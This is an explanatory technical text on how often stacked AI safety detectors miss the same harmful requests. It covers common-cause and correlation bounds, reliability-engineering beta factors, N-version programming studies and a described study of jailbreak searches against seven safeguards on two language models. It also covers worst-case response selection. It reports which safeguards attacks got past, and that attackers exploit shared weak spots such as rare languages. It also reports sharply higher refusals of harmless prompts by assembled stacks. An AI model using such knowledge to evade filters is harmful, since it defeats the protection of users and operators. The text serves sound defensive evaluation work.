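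The bound that holds under any dependence can also be lower than γ. If one detector misses at most 0.5% of all harmful requests, including those that arrive during X, the stack misses at most 0.5% too, even if γ is 1%. If γ is 10%, the common-cause bound for A, B and C is 10.02%, but if B's overall miss rate is known to be 4%, the stack misses at most 4%. When the premises of both bounds hold, the operator can use the smaller one.

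### Two detectors with correlated misses

For two detectors there is an exact formula. Record a 1 for each harmful request that a detector misses and a 0 for each that it catches. If ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' records, and ε₁ and ε₂ are now their actual miss rates and not just upper limits, then

P(both miss) = ε₁ε₂ + ρ√[ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)]

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The product of the two detectors' records is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance is that average minus ε₁ε₂, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A record of ones and zeros with average ε has standard deviation √[ε(1 − ε)].

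Take two detectors that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.3. Both miss the same request with probability

0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 1.675%

compared with 0.25% under independence. The second detector thus misses about a third of whatever the first one misses (1.675 / 5 = 33.5%), although it misses only a twentieth of harmful requests overall. Better detectors don't remove the problem if the correlation stays the same. If both miss rates fall to 1%, the joint miss rate is about 0.31%, or 31 times the figure for independence.

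*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applies a measured correlation of almost exactly this size to two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If both steps must fail to cause harm, as with a veto, the correlation raises the risk from 0.25% to 1.67%. If one failure is enough, as in a simple cascade of detectors, it lowers the risk from 9.75% to 8.33%, because the failures fall on fewer cases.

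Correlations are easy to misread when detectors have different miss rates. The highest possible correlation between B and C is 0.61, not 1, because C misses 100 harmful requests in every 1,000 and B misses only 40. At 0.61, C misses everything that B misses and adds nothing to B in a veto. A reported correlation of 0.6 could therefore look moderate when it is about the worst possible. The joint miss rate is clearer to report and comes from the same data.

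### Why pairs don't settle the case of three

How often each pair of detectors misses the same request doesn't determine how often all three miss it. The table divides 1,000 harmful requests in two ways. In both, detector A misses 50, B misses 40 and C misses 100.

| Which detectors miss the request | One shared blind spot | Three separate overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 40 | 30 |
| B only | 30 | 20 |
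| C only | 90 | 80 |
| A and B, but not C | 0 | 10 |
| A and C, but not B | 0 | 10 |
| B and C, but not A | 0 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | 0 |

Each pair of detectors jointly misses 10 requests in both columns, so the pairwise correlations are the same in both: 0.19 for A and B, 0.08 for A and C, and 0.10 for B and C. Yet the stack misses 1% of harmful requests in one column and none in the other.

Even a correlation of zero in every pair doesn't justify multiplying the three miss rates. With zero correlation, A and B jointly miss 2 requests in 1,000, A and C miss 5, and B and C miss 4. C could still miss the same 2 requests that A and B both miss, which would make the joint miss rate for all three 0.2%, ten times the product. The independence bound holds only if C misses no more than its usual 10% of the requests that A and B both miss, and tests on pairs can't show this.

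Testing one pair is still useful, because every request that all the detectors miss is one that A and B both miss. The joint miss rate of A and B is therefore an upper bound for any veto stack that contains them. If they jointly miss 0.2% of harmful requests, the operator can claim a miss rate of at most 0.2% for the whole stack, compared with 4% from the individual rates, without assuming anything about the other detectors. The smallest joint miss rate among all the pairs gives the best such bound. It can also be lower than γ, which would show that X is rarer than its limit or doesn't always disable both detectors in the pair.

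To go from pairs to larger stacks, an operator needs a model, and reasonable models give different results. *Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (2019) represents dependence by a factor f that multiplies the joint failure rate once for every layer after the first. For n layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that all fail is f^(n−1) × pⁿ. Each added layer multiplies this chance by f × p, so if f × p is below 1, the chance approaches zero as layers are added.

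The two detectors in the earlier example each have a 5% miss rate, and their joint miss rate is 1.675%. The multiplying model fits these figures if f is 6.7. The common-cause model fits them equally well if a shared failure makes every detector miss 1.55% of harmful requests and each detector independently misses 3.5% of the rest. For three such detectors, the multiplying model predicts a joint miss rate of 0.56% and the common-cause model predicts 1.56%. For five, they predict 0.06% and 1.55%. Measurements on two detectors cannot distinguish the models, so the operator has to test at least three detectors on the same requests.

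### Which miss rates the formula needs

For detector A alone and γ of 1%, the common-cause formula gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.95%, although A's miss rate is supposed to be 5%. The two figures differ because the formula's ε is a limit on the miss rate when X is absent, while tests usually measure an overall miss rate over whatever requests the tester collected.

A safe conversion is simple. Let m be a detector's overall miss rate. The misses that happen while X is absent are only some of all its misses, so

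(1 − P(X)) × P(miss, given not X) ≤ m

Dividing by 1 − P(X), which is at least 1 − γ, gives

P(miss, given not X) ≤ m / (1 − γ)

With γ at 1%, the converted limits for A, B and C are 5.05%, 4.04% and 10.10%, and the bound for the stack rises negligibly, from 1.0198% to 1.0204%. The correction matters more when X is common. With γ at 20%, an overall miss rate of 5% guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 6.25% when X is absent.

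The conversion is right only if X was about as common in the test as it is in real traffic, and in many tests it wasn't. If all the test requests were in English and X is the use of another language, the measured rates already describe the detectors with X absent, so the common-cause formula needs no correction. The bound that assumes nothing about dependence does need one, because B's 4% is no longer its overall miss rate. Under that bound, an operator can claim only that the probability of every detector missing is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 4.96%.

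The bound is more sensitive to the assumption that detectors miss independently when X is absent. Some harmful requests are harder for every detector, and if that makes misses overlap in normal conditions too, the product is no longer a valid limit. Without this assumption, the bound for the stack is again 4.96%. Adding γ to the formula therefore accounts for only one source of shared failure.

### What could be the common-cause event

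Eslamimehr attributes joint failures to factors such as a shared base model or shared training data. These are constant properties of the detectors rather than events, so it makes no sense to say that they happen with a probability of 1%. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides on reliability engineering, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause, which is the basic reason for a failure, from the coupling factor, which is the property that makes several components vulnerable to it. Shared training data is a coupling factor. A root cause might be the lack of training examples in some language, and X would then be the arrival of a harmful request in that language.

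Microsoft's documentation for its Azure content filter describes a case where this could happen. The filter runs several classifiers on prompts and answers. Microsoft trained and tested the text models for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on the same eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. For a stack of such models, X could be the use of any other language, and γ the largest plausible share of harmful requests written in those languages. The bound assumes that every classifier misses those requests, but only a test could show whether they actually do.

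An infrastructure outage is a more literal example of such an event. Suppose all the detectors run on one server cluster, and the service answers requests unchecked when the cluster is down. If harmful requests arrive at a steady rate, a γ of 1% corresponds to about seven hours of downtime a month. Here γ is easy to measure, and the operator can make it almost zero by refusing requests when the detectors don't respond.

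A gap in the written policy is harder to measure. If the policy doesn't mention some kind of harm, the people who label the training data may mark examples of it as harmless, and every detector trained on those labels will learn the same mistake. If the tester uses the same labels, the test will count these misses as correct decisions, and the measured miss rates and the estimate of γ will both be too low.

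An operator who knows of several such causes can give each a probability. If an outage affects at most 0.1% of harmful requests, an unfamiliar language 0.6% and a policy gap 0.2%, γ is at most their sum, 0.9%. Rausand and Lundteigen call this explicit modelling and recommend it where data exist for the specific causes. Implicit modelling adds a single allowance for the remaining causes. A content filter needs both because nobody can list every weakness that several trained models share, but the allowance is the part of γ with the least evidence.

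The operator has to define X without referring to the detectors' results. If X meant "whatever makes every detector miss", γ would be the joint miss rate itself, and the formula would be circular. With a usable definition, someone can tell from a request, or from the state of the servers, whether X is present before running the detectors.

Attackers also make γ unstable. A share of 1% for unfamiliar languages may be accurate this month, but if word spreads that such requests get through, attackers will switch to those languages and the share could approach 100%. The operator can test a detector in a language in advance but can't measure how many attackers will use that language. A limit on the joint miss rate during X is therefore more useful against attackers than a low estimate of how often X occurs.

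### The beta factor in reliability engineering

Engineers have had a simple model of shared failure since 1975, when K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor. It divides the failure rate λ of a component into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The component fails alone at rate (1 − β)λ and together with all similar components at rate βλ, so β is the probability that a given failure has a common cause. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the model has become the default choice because IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, covers it.

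For two identical safety devices, either of which can do the job, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that neither works when needed as approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where τ is the time between inspections. Time enters because a broken sensor stays broken until somebody inspects it. A content detector can miss one request and catch the next, so its version needs only the miss rate ε:

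P(both miss) ≈ [(1 − β)ε]² + βε

If each detector misses 5% and β is 10%, the probability that both miss is about 0.70%, of which the common cause contributes 0.5 percentage points. Adding more copies of the same detector would shrink only the first term, so this model also has a floor, which is in effect βε instead of γ.

The two models give different results when the detectors improve. If both miss rates fall from 5% to 1% and β stays at 10%, the common-cause part falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. In Eslamimehr's model, a γ of 0.5% would stay the same. Which model is better depends on what causes the shared failures. A server failure disables good and bad detectors alike, so a fixed γ suits that case. Better training data may reduce the detectors' shared mistakes along with their separate ones, and a fixed β could then be more accurate. Assuming a fixed β without evidence is riskier, because every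 improvement to a single detector would then appear to reduce the shared failures too.

Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508 has 37 questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. It gives values between 0.5% and 5% for a safety system's logic units and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and the devices that carry out its commands. The two detectors with a correlation of 0.3 have a β of about 31%, well above both ranges, because the common-cause event in the model fitted to them earlier accounts for 1.55 of their 5 percentage points of misses. Humphreys's 1987 checklist assigns roughly this value to equipment with the worst possible rating on every question.

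An operator can't take a β for a content filter directly from these tables. The scores in the tables rest on expert judgement about physical equipment, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the IEC scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are unexplained. The original model also assumes identical components, while a stack is supposed to contain different ones. For different components, engineers use the geometric mean of the failure rates, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider adequate only if the rates are of similar size. With miss rates of 0.1% and 40%, for example, the geometric mean is 2%, and a β of 10% gives a common-cause part of 0.2%. This is impossible because two detectors can't jointly miss more than the 0.1% that the better one misses.

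## Whether detectors fail on different inputs

Detectors can differ in vendor, training data, method or the kind of input they read, and still miss the same harmful requests. A veto stack gains from these differences only when one detector catches harmful requests that another misses. An operator can learn from product descriptions how two detectors differ in design, but has to run both on the same harmful requests to find out whether they miss different ones.

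*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share: their training data, their underlying model, their vendor and training procedure, the software and instructions around them, their method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying from a second vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the underlying model, but much of the training data usually stays the same because vendors draw on the same public text. Ghanem expects a different method of checking to help more. A fixed rule doesn't share a trained model's blind spots for the kinds of fault the rule covers.

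Giving detectors different inputs can also help, since an output detector may catch an openly harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. But a gap in the policy used to label both detectors' training data would still affect both.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several people write programs for the same task and the system follows the majority. Estimates of its reliability assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

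Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared their results with a 28th program's, which had already been run on several million tests.

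The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. At these rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. They actually did so in 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance can't explain the difference. At least three programs failed in 704 of those cases, and eight failed in two of them.

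The overlap varied so much from pair to pair that an average over many pairs is a poor guide to any one of them. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the California programs failed in every one of those cases. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once. Adding the California program to the Virginia one would not help in an arrangement that works if either program works, such as a veto stack. In another pair, one program failed 1,149 times and the other 9,656 times, but they failed together only 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

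Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The common faults they analysed all involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

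The experiment covered one task and short programs, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that the result would hold for others. They objected to the predicted size of the benefit from using several programs, but didn't conclude that several programs are no better than one.

### Why hard inputs make misses overlap

One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had already worked out the consequences for independently written programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), and the same mathematics applies to detectors.

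Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy and half are hard. Each of two detectors misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, so each misses 10% overall. Suppose also that, among requests of equal difficulty, a miss by one detector doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give a joint miss rate of 1%.

In an example with 10,000 easy and 10,000 hard requests, the first detector misses 100 easy ones, and the second misses one of those. The first also misses 1,900 hard ones, and the second misses 361 of those. Both detectors therefore miss 362 of the 20,000 requests, or 1.81%. The product of the two detectors' miss rates is lower than this because 95% of the 2,000 requests the first detector misses are hard, and the second detector does badly on hard requests.

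For the general formula, let θ(x) be the probability that a detector misses request x. The average miss rate is E[θ], where E stands for the average over all harmful requests. Two detectors that are independent on each request both miss x with probability θ(x)², so

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step is the definition of variance. In the example, the variance is 0.09² = 0.0081, which is the extra 0.81 percentage points. Independence holds only if the variance is zero, meaning all requests are equally difficult. Improving the detectors doesn't by itself make requests equally difficult, since a few can still be very hard even when the average miss rate is low.

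The correlation between the two detectors' misses in this example is only 0.09, yet their joint miss rate is almost twice the product of their individual miss rates. This ratio grows with each added detector. For three, the joint miss rate is 0.343% and the product is 0.1%. If no available detector can catch certain requests, θ equals 1 for them, and their share of all harmful requests is a floor on the joint miss rate, like γ in the common-cause bound.

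Eckhardt and Lee studied majority votes, where the effect can be worse. Suppose each detector has a 60% chance of missing some very hard request. If any one of three detectors can veto the request, it gets through with probability 21.6%. If two of the three must flag it, it gets through with probability 64.8%, and adding more voters raises that probability further. In another of their hypothetical cases, a single program failed on average on two of every 10,000 inputs. An engineer who assumed independence would use five programs to get below one failure in a billion, but under their model, 17 were needed.

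These results are averages over all the programs that people might write. Likewise, if we pick a detector at random from those that developers might build, θ(x) is the chance that it misses x. A particular pair can do better or worse than the average, as the varying overlaps between Knight and Leveson's pairs show.

### Detectors with different weak spots

The calculation above assumes that the same requests are hard for both detectors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If developers use different methods, each method can have its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

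P(both miss) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the requests that are hard for one detector tend to be easy for the other, and the joint miss rate is then lower than if the detectors missed requests independently. In every case in the table, the first detector misses 1% of one half of the requests and 19% of the other half. The second detector misses 10% overall, but the split of its misses between the halves varies from case to case.

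| Second detector (invented) | Misses in first half | Misses in second half | Both miss, all requests | Both miss, second half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spot | 1% | 19% | 1.81% | 3.61% |
| No weak spot | 10% | 10% | 1.00% | 1.90% |
| Opposite weak spot | 19% | 1% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The last column covers the case where attackers send only requests from the second half, which is harder for the first detector. The joint miss rate doubles if the detectors share a weak spot and stays the same if they have opposite weak spots. All of these models assume a fixed mix of inputs, which is reasonable for radar echoes but not for people trying to get past the filters.

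Detectors with opposite weaknesses are hard to find. Ghanem notes that if one underlying property makes inputs harder for both systems, the covariance can't be negative. For example, a request in a rare language is likely to be hard for any text classifier. The operator has to find detectors for which different properties cause difficulty, and then check that they behave that way.

Littlewood and Miller derived an optimal way to distribute different methods for certain systems that work as long as one component works, as when any one filter can veto. For two-of-three votes, they found no simple result that holds without conditions nobody can verify in practice. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability but no agreement on how much. They concluded that engineers have to assess the actual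 dependence between versions, which is hard. Salako and Strigini (2013) also call the experimental evidence limited and hard to generalise, especially to highly reliable systems.

### Seven safeguards around two language models

In their August 2026 preprint, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed applied these questions to AI filters. They write that developers often recommend stacking safeguards, but that nobody had measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs.

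Their stack has seven safeguards. A likelihood filter blocks prompts containing a passage to which the language model assigns very low probability, and a simpler statistic flags odd tokens without using a model. A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks both prompts and answers. Two linear probes read activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. The other two safeguards change how the model answers instead of blocking anything. An instruction encourages the model to refuse, and a perturbation aggregator runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority.

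Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the weakly protected Vicuna-7B as their main model so that the safeguards would sometimes fail and they could compare the failures. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. Both are small open models from 2023. The researchers used 100 harmful behaviours (requests for a particular harmful output) and attacked each safeguard separately in three independent runs. The main attack was a genetic search, which varies and selects prompts automatically. In the second attack, another language model wrote and revised the prompts. The table gives the results for Vicuna and the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered.

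| Safeguard in place | Success of genetic search | Success of language-model attacker | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Odd-token statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
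| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the genetic search's success rate. The aggregator reduced it slightly, and the other five safeguards left it within the margin of error of the rate with no safeguard.

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form but none of the 300 prompts that the search produced, so a test on ordinary harmful prompts can be very misleading. The early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

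### Three quantities and a control

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerable behaviours.** The attacker writes a new prompt for each safeguard, and the researcher records which behaviours get past both.
- **Joint misses on one input.** Both safeguards face the same prompt, and the researcher records whether both let it through.
- **Success against the assembled stack.** The attacker works against all the safeguards together.

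The formulas for joint misses require both detectors to receive the same prompt. If a behaviour gets past each detector with a different prompt, but no single prompt gets past both, it counts as a shared vulnerability but not as a joint miss.

The researchers needed a baseline for the shared vulnerable behaviours. Some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, so even two attacks on a model with no safeguard will tend to succeed on the same ones. To get the baseline, they ran the attack three times against the bare model. The correlation between the runs' results averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

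Without the guard model, the stack contains 15 pairs of safeguards, with correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs were above the control, but by at most 0.026, and the uncertainty range for a typical pair was 0.343 wide, so no pair clearly exceeded the control.

This doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. If they did, the correlations would be about zero, and these correlations are far from zero. If the two probes failed independently, about 55% of the behaviours would get past both, but 67% did.

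Two useless safeguards would also produce a correlation close to the control, since attacking the model behind either one is the same as attacking the bare model. Most of these safeguards were close to useless against this attack. The comparison shows only that the experiment found no overlap attributable to the design of a particular pair. The uncertainty ranges were so wide that the experiment could easily have missed moderate overlap.

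The guard model's correlations with the others are much lower, at 0.014 to 0.110, mainly because the guard let so little through. Its correlation with the likelihood filter, 0.110, is about the highest possible when the guard fails 3% of the time and the filter fails 72% of the time. Practically every behaviour that got past the guard also got past the filter.

### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

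The researchers also estimated how much of the correlation comes from some behaviours being easier to elicit. They first adjusted for how often the attack succeeded on each behaviour with no safeguard. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of it. They then fitted a model close in spirit to Eckhardt and Lee's:

log-odds of success = a(safeguard) + u(behaviour)

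Here a depends only on the safeguard and u only on the behaviour. The model assumes that the safeguards fail independently for a given behaviour. It predicts an average correlation of 0.487 from difficulty alone, which is 83% of the observed average.

Those shares depend on the conditions. By the first method, difficulty explained 48% of the correlation under the language-model attacker and 34% on Llama-2. The rest could come from the safeguards' designs, the choice of test behaviours, or grading errors that affect all safeguards alike.

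### The same prompts for every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts to measure how often safeguards miss the same input. The prompts came from the searches against each of the seven safeguards and against the bare model. The guard model blocked 786 of them, the middle-layer probe 30, the odd-token statistic 7, and the likelihood filter and early-layer probe none.

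The filter and the early-layer probe therefore had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, and also with the unprotected model, because neither had done anything. Without the comparison to the unprotected model, an operator might mistake this for a shared blind spot and replace one of them with something different. The researchers recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same prompts.

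A safeguard's block rate doesn't show how many successful attacks it prevents. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with the bare model's because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The odd-token statistic blocked only 295, but many of those would have worked, so its correlation with the bare model was 0.520.

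### The assembled stack

A deployed system faces attacks on the whole stack. Without the guard model, the genetic search got past the other six safeguards together on 57% of attempts. This was slightly better than the best of the six alone, the aggregator, which let through 65%. If the six had failed independently, the combined rate would have been about 14%, the product of their individual rates. The share of behaviours that got past every safeguard separately was much closer to the actual result, at 47%.

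Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the search may explain much of it. Two runs against the bare model each succeed on about 74% of behaviours, but both succeed on only about 67%, because their successes are only partly correlated (0.620). Requiring success in several separate runs therefore makes even an unprotected model look safer than it is. The four pairs of safeguards that the researchers attacked as small stacks show gaps of about this size, between 7 and 9 percentage points, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

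The full stack, including the guard model, let through 7 of 300 attempts, while the guard alone let through 9. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

The increase in false refusals was much clearer. When the researchers tested each safeguard separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, and the difference was the same in all three runs. The harmless prompts were fixed, so chance in a search can't be the cause here. The instruction to refuse and the aggregator both alter how the model answers, and together they produced refusals that neither produced separately. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the predicted refusal rate was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%.

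When any safeguard in a stack can veto, the stack blocks exactly what at least one safeguard would block on its own, provided that none of them changes the request or the model's answer. If one does, an operator has to test the assembled system.

### A second attacker and a second model

The language-model attacker tried a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with the genetic search's 720, and succeeded less often against most safeguards. Against the guard model it succeeded more often, on 19% of attempts compared with the genetic search's 3%. Of the attempts that got past the guard, 55 succeeded only with the language-model attacker, six only with the genetic search and three with both. The language-model attacker did better here despite trying fewer prompts, so the guard must be weaker against its kind of prompt.

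The guard's apparent value depends heavily on the attacker. It reduced the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%, but the other attacker's only from 22% to 19%. The instruction to refuse had looked worthless against the genetic search, but it was the best defence against the other attacker, reducing its success rate to 7%. A longer search might have got past it more often. An operator who had tested only the genetic search would have kept the guard and probably dropped the instruction.

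The comparison with the control came out the same way under the second attacker. The control correlation was 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.030.

On Llama-2, attacks on the bare model succeeded only about 15% of the time, too rarely for a stable comparison. The three control correlations were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. Only the first was available after two runs, and it was higher than the correlation for every pair, which would have seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. After the third run added the two lower values, the data no longer supported that conclusion. Without the guard, the six-safeguard stack let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with 5.3% for its best member alone. The full stack blocked all 300 attempts, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Llama-2 without any safeguard already refused half of one set of harmless prompts and 88% of the other.

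### How reliable the grading was

Another language model graded each answer as harmful or not, and errors in its grades could create or hide correlations. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent it the same answer twice, its grade changed in 4.7% of cases. They had it grade every distinct answer five times, took the majority, and gave identical answers the same grade. Two separate gradings of the same answers then had a correlation of about 0.93, so most of the variation behind the control of 0.620 came from the attack rather than the grader.

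The grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had succeeded. A second grader judged 167 of those 240 harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have underestimated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

One of the two researchers graded 618 answers without seeing the automatic verdicts. The researcher agreed with the automatic grader on 79% of a random sample of clear cases, but on only 56% of cases where the grader's five verdicts had differed. The researcher judged 494 answers harmful, compared with 402 for the automatic graders. Using the human grades where available lowered the control to 0.594, and no pair exceeded it, so the main result still held. Grading errors of this size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could affect the small differences among the weaker safeguards.

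The study also covers only single prompts, not conversations, and its two models are far smaller than current commercial ones. The method would be most useful for detectors that almost never fail, but it works badly for them because a detector with so few failures can't be meaningfully compared with another. Alotaibi and Ahmed offer no solution to this.

### Errors shared by models from different companies

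Many detectors are themselves language models, so it matters whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that models from different leading companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their separate error rates would predict. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. He also cites two 2026 preprints that used AI coding agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment and found many shared failures.

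If more capable detectors also make more similar mistakes, upgrading them may reduce a stack's misses less than expected. The invented pair of detectors each miss 5% of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, and both miss 1.68% of them. If new versions each missed only 3%, but with a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 1.55%. The stack's miss rate would fall by only 8%, even though each detector's fell by 40%.

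Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict shared errors without access to a model's internals. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten the answers of two models together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

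If two texts share many patterns, the program can reuse those from the first when it compresses the second, so the distance between them is small. The researchers then corrected for similarities that come only from how often each character occurs.

Next they tested the same models on ten benchmarks with definite answers and measured how often both models in a pair chose the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible, pairs with the smallest corrected distance scored 0.167 on average and pairs with the largest scored 0.086. Distance in meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. So two models can differ in how they phrase the same ideas, or in the ideas they express, without this indicating whether they share errors.

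The compression measure predicts shared errors only weakly. After adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning, its rank correlation with shared errors was −0.216, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the rankings. Even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, and none of these studies measured how often guard models from different companies miss the same harmful request.

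### What this implies for choosing detectors

An operator who already has one detector should judge a second by how it performs on the harmful requests that the first misses. For example, three hypothetical detectors, A, B and C, miss 50, 40 and 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests, respectively. If B misses 20 of the 50 that A misses and C misses only five of them, a filter in which either A or B can veto a request lets through 2% of harmful requests. The same filter with A and C lets through 0.5%, although C is the worst of the three on its own.

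When either detector can veto a request, the filter refuses fewer harmless requests if the detectors' false alarms overlap. The best detector to add to A would therefore catch the harmful requests A misses, while any harmless requests it flags would be ones A already flags. In the example, C flags 2% of harmless requests and B flags 0.5%, so the operator must still decide whether C's additional protection is worth the extra refusals.

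An operator can use differences in vendor, training data, method and input to list candidate detectors. To choose among them, the operator needs to test them and the unprotected model on the same prompts, using more than one kind of attack. A detector's ranking can change with the attack, as the guard model's did, and a detector that looks redundant against one kind of attack may be the only one that works against another.

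## Choosing a response under worst-case probabilities

After the detectors score a request, the system still has to decide how to respond when the request is probably harmless but could be dangerous. For each possible response, SAGE calculates the expected harm under the worst plausible probabilities, called the robust risk, and compares it with a fixed ceiling. It allows for errors in the probabilities because traffic may have changed since the operator calibrated the detectors, and a small error matters a lot when the worst outcome is rare and severe.

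### Five responses and five conditions

SAGE can respond to a request in five ways:

- give a normal answer
- give a limited answer that stays within safe bounds
- refuse, and suggest something safe instead
- send the case to internal review, with as little of the user's data as possible
- start an incident process that somebody has already authorised

The incident process needs a valid authorisation token and a separate check of the operator's legal duties, so a detector can't start it. Eslamimehr calls the responses that remain after such checks "legal".

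Eslamimehr describes the unknown true situation behind a request with five conditions, numbered from 0 (benign) to 4 (corroborated, imminent severe harm), and doesn't name the three in between. Each combination of response and condition has a catastrophic loss between 0 and 1, which measures how much the response would help someone do severe harm.

If the operator knew the probability of each condition, the expected loss of a response would be its five losses, each multiplied by the probability of its condition, added together. Instead, the operator has an ambiguity set, the set of probability distributions that are plausible given the evidence. The robust risk K of a response is its largest expected loss over that set:

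K(r) = max over π in the ambiguity set of Σ C(r, z) × π(z)

Here r is the response, z the condition, C the loss and π one of the plausible distributions.

SAGE then excludes every legal response whose robust risk is above the risk ceiling the operator fixes in the signed release record. From the remaining responses, it selects the one with the lowest secondary cost, a weighted sum of help denied to harmless users, intrusion on privacy, work for reviewers and delay. If no responses remain, it selects the legal response with the lowest robust risk.

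The secondary cost is also a worst case over the ambiguity set, but not necessarily under the same probabilities. The worst case for answering a doubtful request is that it is dangerous, and the worst case for refusing it is that it is benign. SAGE uses both worst cases at once, although the request can't be both dangerous and benign.

### The contamination formula

To calculate a robust risk, the operator has to say which distributions are plausible. SAGE's default is to assume that the estimated probabilities are right except for a share e, the declared tolerance, which could be distributed over the conditions in any way at all. Every plausible distribution is then a mixture:

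π = (1 − e) × estimate + e × any distribution

The expected loss splits in the same way. The estimate contributes (1 − e) times the expected loss under the estimate, which is a fixed number. The unknown part contributes e times some average of the five losses. An average can't exceed the largest loss, and it equals the largest loss if the unknown part puts all its probability on the worst condition. Therefore

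K = (1 − e) × expected loss + e × largest loss

When e is 0, K is the ordinary expected loss. As e approaches 1, K approaches the largest possible loss, however small its estimated probability. K never falls as e rises, so an operator who raises e to reflect more doubt may rule out some permitted responses but cannot add any. Eslamimehr made this set the default because an auditor can check the formula directly.

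The invented case in the table shows the formula at work.

| Condition | Estimated probability | Loss of a normal answer | Loss of a limited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (benign) | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 (imminent severe harm) | 0.002 | 1 | 0.3 |

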